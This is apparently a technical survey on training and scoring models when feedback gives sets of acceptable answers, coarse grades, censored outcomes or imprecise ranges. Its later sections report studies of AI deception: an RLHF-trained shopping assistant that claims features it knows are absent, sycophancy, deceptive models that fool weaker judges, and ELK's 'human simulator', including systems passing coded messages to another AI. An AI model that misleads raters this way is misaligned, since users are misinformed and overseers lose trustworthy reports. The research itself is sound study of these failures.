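Suppose the acceptable set is {A} in 40% of cases, {B} in 40% and {A, B} in 20%. Each answer is acceptable 60% of the time. Predicting {A, B} gives the fewest wrong labels, an average of 0.8 versus 1 for {A}. But {A, B} is exactly right in only 20% of cases, compared with 40% for {A}.

### Learning from one correct answer per question

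Training data often contain just one correct answer to each question, such as a single worked solution from a textbook. An ordinary proper loss on such data rewards the model for reporting how often the person who wrote the answers would give each one. Ranking answers by that frequency can give a different order from ranking them by their chance of acceptance. *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (2018) gives an example in which three labels, A, B and C, are correct with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Picking one correct label at random for each item changes these to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, so the label that is least often correct comes first. This happens, for instance, if the correct set is {A, B} for half of the items, {A} for a tenth and {C} for the rest. C is then picked every time it is correct, but A and B are each picked only half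 the time when both are correct.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied a learner that sees one correct answer per question and must answer new questions correctly. They compare two assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers belongs to a small family. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fine-tuning on example answers, then works well because the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution. The second is that only the notion of correctness belongs to a small family, and the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. They argue that the second assumption is weaker when the demonstrator is always correct, since it is easier to describe what makes a proof valid than how a particular student writes proofs.

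Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption, even with two answers and two possible notions of correctness. Suppose that under one notion only 0 is correct on every question, and under the other both 0 and 1 are. The first notion is the right one, so every demonstration is 0, but these demonstrations are also compatible with the second. A learner that allows any distribution over correct answers can therefore answer 0 on every training question and 1 on every new one. This maximizes the likelihood just as well as always answering 0. If almost all test questions are new, the learner's accuracy can be close to zero.

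Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can still fail if we assume that the demonstrator chooses evenly among the correct answers. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, and the learner considers two notions of correctness. Answers 1 to 11 are correct under the first notion, and answers 11 to 20 are correct under the second. The first is true, and the demonstrator always gives answer 11. Under the even-choice assumption, answer 11 has a probability of 1/11 if the first notion is true and 1/10 if the second is. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the second, and the learner spreads its answers evenly over 11 to 20. Only answer 11 is correct, so the learner is right 10% of the time. More demonstrations of answer 11 would further favor the second notion.

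In both examples a cautious learner could simply give the answer that every surviving notion accepts. Joshi and colleagues' method extends this idea to cases with no such answer. Every notion of correctness starts with a weight of 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the largest total weight of notions that accept it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but not whether its own answer was correct.
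3. It discards every notion that rejects the demonstration.
4. It doubles the weight of every notion that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

The last step helps even though the learner's answer could have been right. The learner chose the heaviest answer, so the notions that accept it weigh at least as much as those that accept the demonstration. This is still true after leaving out the notions that accept both, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value of N, the number of notions. The true notion survives every round, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed N, so M is at most log₂ N.

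With 1,000 candidate notions of correctness, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, however many questions it sees and however the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. A simple majority vote among the surviving notions is only guaranteed to make no more than 999.

For a fixed training set of m questions, the learner runs through the data once and then answers each new question with the rule from a randomly chosen step. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is no more than

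(16 ln N + 12 ln(2/δ))/m.

For 1,000 notions, 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.5%. It doesn't depend on the number of possible or correct answers. A version with gentler updates also handles demonstrators who make mistakes, but it needs more data.

The guarantee covers whether answers are correct, but not their probabilities. Joshi and colleagues show that the demonstrator's distribution may be impossible to learn even when answering correctly is trivial. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, no training is necessary, but no amount of data would reveal which answers the demonstrator prefers on new questions. Their method is also hard to use in practice because a direct implementation stores a weight for every notion of correctness, and the number of notions grows exponentially with the number of parameters used to describe them. Applying it to a language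 model would require an approximation, which they leave to future work.

### Models that list several answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a language model to list K different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of acceptable answers minus the average Brier loss of the K confidences. With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward from the previous section.

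The Brier penalty on each answer has a weight of 1/K, which is within the limit of 1 that Tan and colleagues derived for single answers. The model therefore scores best by listing the K answers most likely to be acceptable and reporting its true confidence in each. It can't gain by including a deliberately wrong answer.

The reward depends only on each answer's chance of being acceptable, so it ignores which answers are acceptable together. Suppose A and B are both acceptable in 60% of cases and only C is acceptable in the other 40%. A model that lists two answers gets a higher reward for A and B, which contain 1.2 acceptable answers on average, than for A and C, which contain 1. But a list of A and C always includes an acceptable answer, while a list of A and B contains none in 40% of cases. This conflict disappears when only one answer can be acceptable in each case, because counting the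 acceptable answers is then the same as checking whether the list contains one.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's details and symptoms and suggests diagnoses, several of which may count as correct. HotPotQA-Modified has one right answer per question, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs are missing. MBPP consists of short programming problems, each with many correct solutions.

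For comparison, three separate responses were sampled from models trained to give one answer. The table shows the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three on DDXPlus, apparently counting repeated diagnoses once. It also shows the accuracy of a single answer, which is the first one listed for models that list answers. The calibration errors also refer to a single answer.

| Training | DDXPlus, right per set | DDXPlus, top-1 accuracy | DDXPlus, calibration error | HotPotQA, calibration error |
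|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, acceptance only | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Three answers, acceptance only | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Training the model to list answers produced more correct diagnoses and used a little over half as many tokens, but it made the first diagnosis less accurate. Part of this trade-off comes from simply asking for a list. When Puri and colleagues prompted the acceptance-only, single-answer model for three diagnoses without retraining it, its top-1 accuracy also fell to 0.42, while the number of correct diagnoses rose only to 0.67.

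On MBPP, by contrast, listing improved both measures. The number of correct programs per set rose from 0.98 to 1.35, and the accuracy of a single program rose from 29% to 49%. The gain in variety is harder to judge, because the researchers counted two programs as different whenever their parsed code differed. In one example, they counted three programs as different, but two of them compare the lengths of the same two strings and differ only in where they store intermediate results.

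The confidences were accurate on DDXPlus but not on HotPotQA-Modified. Only one answer could be right for each HotPotQA-Modified question, so a format rule required the three confidences to add up to no more than 1. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make them add up to exactly 1, which implies that the right answer is certain to be on the list, but it was there only 27% of the time. The calibration error of the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer RLCR model. The totals can't always have equalled 1, because that would have produced a calibration error of about 0.73 for the whole list, and the measured error was 0.44.

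The reward didn't favour this habit. If the three answers have true chances of 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05, stating 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 lowers the average reward by about 0.06. Puri and colleagues suggest that the model didn't explore enough during training to learn to state lower totals. The same habit would do less harm on DDXPlus, where the lists contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, which is fairly close to 1.

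*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) addresses models that state a confidence for each of several answers and sometimes give totals such as 110%, which is impossible if only one answer can be right. Its method has the model reason about a probability distribution over all the possible answers. If several answers can be right at once, however, a total of 110% may be accurate, and forcing it down to 100% would make the confidences wrong. A designer therefore has to decide whether more than one answer can be right before imposing any rule on the total.

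### Should an objective reward variety?

Lochab and colleagues argue that a model should spread its probability evenly over all correct answers. Their main theoretical reason is robustness. Suppose A and B are both correct, but one later stops working, perhaps because it is a program that relies on a library that is no longer available. A model that splits its answers evenly still succeeds half the time, while one that always answers A fails every time if A is the one that stopped working. They prove that an even split protects best against the worst case. It has no advantage on average if A and B are equally likely to stop working, since every mixture then succeeds half the time.

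They also tested the idea in GRPO by adding a penalty for uneven distributions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across five mathematics benchmarks, in a single attempt and in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | With penalty, 1 attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | With penalty, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
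| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The penalty improved results when the model had many attempts. It made little difference when the model had only one, except on the smallest model, where it lowered the score by 2 percentage points.

Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view and see no reason for a model to match any particular distribution over the correct answers. Someone who enters a mathematics competition needs only one complete proof, though the set of correct proofs includes every variation in wording and punctuation. Even where people disagree about the answer, Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model should give a fuller response that reflects the uncertainty instead of answering differently each time someone asks.

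The wording of proofs also makes an "even" distribution hard to define. If one method has 900 possible wordings and another has 100, an even spread over texts would use the first method 90% of the time. Lochab and colleagues' theory of collapse avoids this problem by treating all solutions with the same strategy as one answer, but their penalty uses the probabilities of individual responses.

Other ways of choosing among the mixtures lead to different distributions. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. Dymetman shows that as the weight on this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best distribution keeps the base model's proportions among the acceptable answers. If the base model gives three acceptable answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, the result is 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 instead of a third each.

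A real model may be unable to represent that distribution, and a weak penalty can then still lead to collapse. In Dymetman's example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so the easiest way to produce a valid sequence is to repeat a symbol. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the model gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. With a weight of 0.1, it gave 97% to a single sequence.

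*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads a model to give answers in proportion to their rewards. When all acceptable answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the model gives each acceptable answer equally often. When chances of acceptance differ, the model's answers are accepted less often than if it always gave the answer most likely to be accepted. For example, if the rater accepts A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time, the model answers A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, so its acceptance rate is 78% instead of the 90% it would get with A alone.

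Variety doesn't raise the chance of acceptance for a user who takes only one answer. If the user can check several answers, for example by running each program, the value of variety depends on whether the answers fail on the same questions. The table gives the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds for the two groups of questions from earlier, in which A and B each have a 50% chance of being acceptable.

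| How the model answers | Exactly one of A and B is acceptable | Both or neither are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 50% | 50% |
| Two independent draws, evenly split | 75% | 50% |
| A and B once each | 100% | 50% |

An even split helps only in the first group, and even there it is worse than listing both answers, because two draws from it are the same half of the time. If users will check K answers, a designer can reward the list for containing at least one acceptable answer. Joshi and colleagues have a version of their method for this case, which chooses each further answer to satisfy the notions of correctness that all the earlier answers fail. With 1,000 notions and three answers per question, the learner fails to list a correct answer at most 4 times, compared with 9 when it gives one answer.

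## Coarse ratings and reports that leave a probability open

Many raters grade answers instead of passing or failing them. Each grade covers a set of finer scores. For example, if an answer's quality is a whole number from 0 to 10, a rater might report only whether it is low (0–3), middle (4–6) or high (7–10).

### What grades determine

Everyone can see the grade, so a designer can score a learner's forecast of it with an ordinary proper loss. The Brier and logarithmic losses ignore the order of the grades. The ranked probability score accounts for the order by adding a Brier loss for each boundary between grades, here one for the probability that the grade is low and one for the probability that it is low or middle.

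Suppose the grade turns out to be high. One learner gave the low, middle and high grades probabilities of (0, 0.4, 0.6), and another gave them (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both have a Brier loss of 0.32 and a logarithmic loss of 0.51. The ranked probability score is 0.16 for the first and 0.32 for the second, because the second put 0.4 on the low grade, which is further from the truth than the middle one. All three losses are strictly proper for the probabilities of the grades. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the ranked probability score to continuous quantities by integrating over every possible boundary.

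None of these losses can reward the true probabilities of the finer scores, because three grades cannot meet the rank condition for eleven scores. Suppose the rater gives 10% of answers a low grade, 30% a middle grade and 60% a high grade. The mean quality is lowest if every answer has the lowest score in its grade:

0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4.

It is highest if every answer has the highest score in its grade:

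0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.1.

The share of perfect tens could be anything from 0 to 60%. Collecting more grades of the same kind would not narrow either range.

This matters when comparing systems by their grades. A second system with 20% low, 20% middle and 60% high grades looks slightly worse than the first, but its mean quality is between 5.0 and 7.8, so it could be better. The first system is certain to have the higher mean only if the other's grades are much worse, such as 50% low, 30% middle and 20% high, which give a mean of at most 5.3.

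An analyst can get a single figure by assuming a shape for the distribution. A bell curve with boundaries at 3.5 and 6.5 fits these grades if its mean is about 7.2. But a bell curve has two parameters, and three shares that add up to 100% contain two independent numbers, so a bell curve fits almost any three shares exactly. The grades therefore can't show whether the assumption is right. Here the curve puts about 13% of answers above the top of the scale.

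### What a reward for grades encourages

When a learner chooses its answers instead of only forecasting grades, a reward that depends on the grade gives it no reason to improve an answer within the same grade. Suppose answers with a quality of 7 to 10 all get a high grade, and an answer with a quality of 6 gets one grade lower. The learner is then rewarded for improving an answer from 6 to 7, but not from 7 to 10. If half of its answers have a quality of 10 and half have a quality of 6, changing them all to 7 doubles the share of high grades but lowers the mean quality from 8 to 7.

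The boundaries also affect how much risk the learner takes. Suppose low, middle and high grades earn 0, 1 and 2.

| Quality of the answers | Mean quality | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 or 7, with equal chances | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Always 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 or 10, with equal chances | 8 | 1.5 |

The learner gains by taking risks when its answers are just below a rating boundary and by avoiding them when its answers are just above one, even if the other choice would give better answers on average.

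Rater errors soften the boundaries between grades a little. If the rater judges an answer one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low equally often, an answer of quality 7 gets a high grade with probability 0.75 and an answer of quality 8 always does. Improving an answer from 7 to 8 then raises its chance of a high grade, but improving it from 8 to 10 still has no effect.

### Censored outcomes

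Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, has the most developed theory for scoring forecasts against sets of this kind. If a patient leaves a study after three years without an event, the observation is right-censored, meaning researchers know only that any event comes later. An event is interval-censored if researchers know only that it happened between two times, such as two check-ups, so it resembles a middle grade.

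*Countdown Regression* (2018) applies the logarithmic loss to an interval-censored outcome by scoring the total probability the forecast gives to the interval. This is the candidate-sum loss applied to times. For other losses, *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) censors the forecast in the same way as the observation and then scores it. If a study ends after five years, the forecast keeps its probabilities for times up to five years and combines the rest into one probability for "later". This is forward correction with the study's design in place of the mixing matrix.

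The recipe needs another step if patients leave at different times. When researchers observe a patient's event, they usually don't know when that patient would otherwise have left. Jonkers and colleagues average the score over all the leaving times that fit the observation, weighting each time by its probability.

Suppose 20% of patients have an event in the first year, 30% in the second and 50% later. Half of the patients leave after one year, regardless of their health. Researchers want to estimate the probability of an event within two years, which is 50%. They observe one in 35% of patients: the 20% with first-year events and half of the 30% with second-year events. Another 25% stay for two years without an event, and the remaining 40% leave before their outcome is known. Ignoring this last group would give an estimate of 35/60, or 58%.

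That estimate is too high because the researchers see every first-year event, including those of patients who would have left before two years. The corrected Brier loss therefore gives first-year events a weight of one half. Events then have a total weight of 10% + 15% = 25%, the same as the patients without an event, so the best report is 50%.

*Countdown Regression* also proposed a version of the CRPS for censored data and described it as proper. According to Jonkers and colleagues, later work showed that it is not always proper. This version omits the reduced weight for early events, so in this example it would reward a report of 58%.

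Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores are proper under two assumptions. The first is that, among patients who look the same to the learner, when a patient leaves the study is independent of when the event occurs. If instead the 30% with second-year events had all felt ill and left after one year, the researchers would see no second-year events, and the learner's best report for two years would be 20%.

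The second assumption is that the researchers use the true probabilities of leaving at each time. They can estimate these probabilities, but must do so separately from the forecast they are scoring. The scores in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) need weights that depend on the true distribution of event times, which is what the learner is trying to forecast. In simulations, Jonkers and colleagues' scores ranked the true forecast best, while scores with weights taken from the forecast sometimes ranked forecasts in the wrong order.

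Even when both assumptions hold, a strictly proper score determines the forecast only for times at which some patients would still be in the study. If 40% of patients have had no event when a study ends after five years, the data put a lower bound on the mean time to the event, but no upper bound. The mean quality of graded answers does have an upper bound, because the scale stops at 10.

### Finer feedback

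When patients leave a study at different times, researchers learn about more of the timeline than they would from a single cut-off. A designer can similarly learn about more of the quality scale by changing the rater's threshold from one answer to the next. Suppose the rater reports only whether an answer's quality is at least t, where t is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. An answer of quality 7 passes for seven of the ten values, so if passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, its average reward is 0.7. Each extra point of quality raises the average by 0.1, anywhere on the scale.

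The pass rates at the ten boundaries also determine the distribution of scores, and the mean quality is ten times the overall pass rate. But the learner must not know the boundary when it answers, and the rater must apply each boundary accurately. A rater who can't tell an 8 from a 9 provides no useful feedback at that boundary.

A rubric replaces one fine-grained judgement with several simple ones. If an answer's quality is the number of rubric points it satisfies, out of ten, its expected quality is the sum of the probabilities that it satisfies each point. A sum of Brier losses, one for each point, therefore rewards the learner for reporting probabilities that add up to the correct expected quality.

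Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, developed a method for scoring written reports in this way. They applied it to a course in which students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews the same work. The method has four steps:

1. A language model turns the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as "Part B is correct".
2. It records whether the instructor agrees with each point for each piece of homework. The share of agreement is the prior probability of that point.
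3. It reads a student's review and marks each point as "agree", "disagree" or "no comment".
4. A proper score compares these marks with the instructor's.

The method assumes that a student either knows the truth about a point or has no information beyond the prior probability, so "no comment" counts as reporting the prior. For example, suppose Part B is correct in 80% of the homework. One of Wu and Hartline's scores, which they call V-shaped, then works as follows.

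| The review says | Part B is correct | Part B is wrong | Average for a student who doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't checked gains nothing by guessing, and finding a rare mistake earns the most. But the score doesn't reward an exact probability. A student who thinks Part B is correct with probability 0.81 does best to say it is correct, just like a student who is certain.

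*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps this method but fits the scores to human ratings. The instructor rated each student's review from 0 to 10. Copying those ratings directly could encourage students to guess or pad their reviews, so Lu and colleagues look for the proper score closest to the ratings. Each point has six adjustable numbers, one for each combination of what the review says and what is true. An algorithm chooses them to minimize the squared difference between the total score and the instructor's rating, under two constraints. A student who knows the truth must do at least as well by stating it as by saying anything else, and a student who doesn't know must do at least as well by making no comment as by making one. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

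The data were 516 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes, covering 22 assignments. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with ratings from a language model in place of the instructor's. The table compares their fitted score with a constant score and two versions of Wu and Hartline's method. One version averages over all the points, and the other uses only the point on which the student expects to do best.

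| Score | Squared error, instructor | Correlation, instructor | Squared error, language model | Correlation, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 1.73 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 3.74 | – | 4.14 | – |
| Unfitted, average | 9.54 | 0.29 | 7.05 | 0.33 |
| Unfitted, best point | 18.36 | 0.21 | 17.07 | 0.25 |

The fitted score accounts for a little over half of the variation in the instructor's ratings. The unfitted scores were never adjusted to the instructor's scale, so the correlations are a fairer way to compare the two. Each assignment has its own points and only about 23 reviews, so part of the improvement may come from fitting quirks of those reviews.

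The method also needs an instructor's review to compare against, which takes much more work to produce than a grade. Wu and Hartline suggest that such scores could improve the training of language models, but they didn't test this. A rubric also has thresholds, so a proof that barely satisfies a point earns as much for it as an excellent one.

### Reporting a range

If the feedback leaves several probabilities possible, a learner could report all of them. For the rater who marks {A, B} or {C}, it could report that A has a probability between 0 and 0.8. Philosophers and statisticians call such a report an imprecise forecast. A designer who wants honest ranges needs a score that rewards them, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper score of the usual kind exists for imprecise forecasts.

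Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of this theorem to show that six premises about beliefs and their inaccuracy contradict one another:

- *Imprecision*: a belief is a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.4 to 0.6.
- *Quantifiability*: a single number measures the inaccuracy of a belief.
- *Extensionality*: this number depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens.
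- *Continuity*: a small change in a range changes its inaccuracy only slightly.
- *Admissibility*: if a forecaster considers one belief rational, they must also accept any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- *Strict immodesty*: a rational forecaster considers only their own belief rational. For a score, this means that the honest report is the only best one.

The contradiction comes from the number of dimensions. Every range has two scores, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. Under admissibility and strict immodesty, no range can do at least as well as another in both cases. A range that does better if the event happens must do worse if it doesn't, so all the pairs of scores lie on a single curve. But both ends of a range can vary, so the possible ranges fill a two-dimensional area. A continuous score can't map an area onto a curve without giving two ranges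 the same pair of scores.

Giving up continuity doesn't help much, because the score would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite scores doesn't help either. The philosopher Jim Joyce would give up quantifiability, arguing that an imprecise belief may have no single degree of inaccuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would rather give up strict immodesty, so that an honest report only has to be among the best. They prove that, under some further plausible conditions, a range then always scores the same as some single probability within it. If that probability is the midpoint, "between 0 and 1" scores the same as "exactly 0.5". They accept this because they think the case for imprecise beliefs rests on the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy, but it makes the score useless to a designer trying to obtain honest ranges.

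In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a related result that doesn't need continuity. They require an honest range to do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the range. Suppose single probabilities get the Brier loss. If a forecaster knows nothing, the honest range includes a probability of 1, under which a report of 1 has no loss. Reporting "between 0 and 1" must therefore have no loss if the event happens and, by the same argument, none if it doesn't. But a forecaster who is sure the probability is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from saying so, and could avoid it by reporting "between 0 and 1" instead. Singh and colleagues show that only scores that ignore the report avoid this problem.

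### Telling the forecaster how the report will be used

Singh and colleagues' solution is to have the forecast's user state in advance how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by using the midpoint or choosing the action with the best worst case. The forecaster receives a share of the benefit from the decision and judges each possible report by the same rule. Honest reporting is then always among the best options, but for any reasonable fixed rule, other reports tie with it. If the user always takes the midpoint, a forecaster who believes "0.4 to 0.6" gets the same result by reporting "0.5".

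To break the tie, the user tells the forecaster how likely each rule is, but picks one at random only after receiving the report. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the user draws a random position between the two ends of the range and acts on the probability at that position. The forecaster judges the result by the probability at the same position in their own range. The table shows how much each report adds to the expected Brier loss, compared with an honest report of "0.4 to 0.6".

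| Report | User takes the midpoint | User takes a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Only the honest report has no extra loss when the position is random. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the score now depends on the random draw as well as on the report and the outcome. It holds only if the forecaster accepts the user's way of resolving the uncertainty, since a forecaster who privately settled on 0.5 would do best to report 0.5.

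Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, also found that the result depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. They keep an ordinary strictly proper score and ask the forecaster to list every single-number forecast they would find acceptable under it. Suppose a coin comes from a factory whose coins land heads either 25% or 75% of the time. A forecaster who accepts any forecast that is best under either probability lists 0.25 and 0.75. One who rejects a forecast only if another does better under both probabilities lists everything from 0.25 to 0.75. One who minimizes the worst-case expected Brier loss lists only 0.5.

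Singh and colleagues leave the use of their score in machine learning to future work. Ordinary training would not preserve the ranges. If an event happens in half of the cases that a learner can't tell apart, the average loss is lowest when both ends of the range are 0.5, whichever position in the range the designer draws. To learn "0.4 to 0.6", the learner would need separate sources of data, such as two hospitals where the event happens in 40% and 60% of cases. The designer would draw a position for each training step and weight the hospitals to match it, counting both equally at the midpoint and only the first at the lower end.

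The score also requires the outcome to become known, but a grade never reveals an answer's exact quality. The designer can instead train two ordinary forecasts with a squared loss, one on the lowest score in each answer's grade and the other on the highest. If 10% of grades are low, 30% middle and 60% high, the best forecasts are 5.4 and 8.1, the lowest and highest possible values of the mean. A user who needs an average quality of at least 5 can rely on the system, but one who needs at least 6 would have to ask the rater for finer scores.

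## Acceptance by a rater versus truth

Raters give verdicts even when nobody knows the truth, so designers often score a model's confidence against the verdict. The problem with this follows from two premises:

1. A strictly proper loss on verdicts is lowest, on average, when the model reports the true probability that the rater will accept its answer.
2. Raters accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, so the probability of acceptance usually differs from the probability that the answer is right.

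The loss therefore rewards a model for accurately reporting how likely the rater is to accept an answer. If an answer is certainly wrong but the rater is certain to accept it, the model minimizes its loss by reporting a confidence of 1.

A designer who knows how often raters err can correct for it, as forward and backward correction do, if the error rates stay the same whatever the model does. But a model that writes its own answers also affects how easily raters notice its mistakes, so the error rates can change with the model.

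### A persuasive answer can beat a better one

Suppose raters accept 95% of right answers, 10% of wrong answers written plainly and 60% of wrong answers written persuasively. A model can give a plain answer with a 70% chance of being right or a persuasive one with a 50% chance. The probabilities of acceptance are

plain: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

persuasive: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775.

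If the reward is 1 for acceptance minus a Brier penalty, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns, on average, the square of the acceptance probability. This is 0.48 for the plain answer and 0.60 for the persuasive one, so the model maximizes its reward by giving the persuasive answer with a stated confidence of 77.5%. That confidence equals the probability that raters will accept the answer, but it is 27.5 percentage points higher than the probability that the answer is true. This isn't confidence reward hacking, because the model still gives the answer that raters are more likely to accept.

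Correcting the verdicts with a single pair of error rates still leaves the persuasive answer ahead of the plain one. If the designer measured the rates on plain answers, the corrected reward for acceptance averages 0.70 for the plain answer and 0.79 for the persuasive one. Any other pair that adds up to less than 1 would give the same order, because the correction subtracts a constant from each verdict and divides the result by a positive constant.

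Separate rates for the two styles would give the right averages, 0.70 and 0.50. But the designer would have to recognize persuasive answers and know the truth about enough of them to measure the rates. Training would then favour any other misleading style that the designer hadn't measured. In this example, training favours a style once raters accept more than 44% of the wrong answers written in it. Error rates do vary this much in practice, since Gupta and Joshi's checker missed far more of the stronger model's wrong answers.

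### What training for approval did to a shopping assistant

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In each scenario, an assistant helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G support, but sees only the prices. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the matter open. The study used 1,200 scenarios of each kind, and another language model classified what the assistant claimed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

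| Assistant's information | Claims the feature is there, before | Claims the feature is there, after | Claim matches the information, before | Claim matches the information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the three kinds of scenario, the share of claims that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions and found that its claims had diverged from those beliefs, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop. The researchers chose the cheapest product because finding the feature at the lowest price would please the shopper most. The figures therefore describe cases where approval and truth conflict sharply, and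 the effect could be much smaller in other cases.

A model can also win approval through flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which bias in human preference data carries over into the reward and makes a model agree with users too readily.

Raters are especially easy to mislead when the model is more capable than they are. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used language models as judges to grade answers from honest and deceptive copies of a larger model. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, using the judge's grades to identify honest answers was less accurate than guessing at random.

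### Reporting the facts or predicting the rater

In the extreme case, a system understands the world well but answers every question with whatever a person would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) call this a human simulator and contrast it with a direct translator, which reports what the system itself has worked out. The standard example is a diamond watched by a camera. If a thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because a person watching the video would think so.

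A model that tells the truth and one that simulates the questioner give the same answers to questions that people answer correctly, so no loss on those answers can distinguish them. On questions that people get wrong, the simulator scores better under an ordinary loss. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that one mislabelled answer is enough to make "say what the questioner believes" fit the data better than "tell the truth".

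In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that even a small advantage of this kind is decisive if the dataset is large enough. For example, suppose raters mislabel 1% of questions and the simulator predicts exactly which ones. Under the logarithmic loss, an honest model can at best assign a 1% chance of error to every label, for an average loss of about 0.08 bits per question, while the simulator's loss is zero. If the honest model started out 2^9,000 times more probable, its lead of 9,000 bits would be gone after about 111,000 questions.

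Christiano fears that the simulator may instead take fewer extra bits to specify. A system that predicts the world must already know a lot about people, so it might need only 1,000 more bits to look up what a person would say, compared with 10,000 to translate its own knowledge into language. These figures are illustrative.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for training a direct translator and published a counterexample to each main family. One family rewards answers that change with the system's internal state, because the simulator's answers depend only on what the camera shows. But a system could earn that reward by using its internal state as a random seed to pick any story that fits the video. Another family rewards answers that help a second AI. But a system could pass information to that AI in code through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle.

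A rater who has to choose one answer will mark "the diamond is there" and penalize the direct translator. If the rater suspects tampering and can accept both answers, the translator avoids the penalty, but so does the simulator. The questions where the rater accepts both answers are also the ones a system could use to pass coded messages.

### Penalizing only definite errors

Christiano proposes something close to set feedback. He would train on a pair of the model's answers only when raters are confident that one is better. In the discussion under *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to his post, he suggests asking whether one answer is "much wronger" than another and training the model not to give definitely wrong answers.

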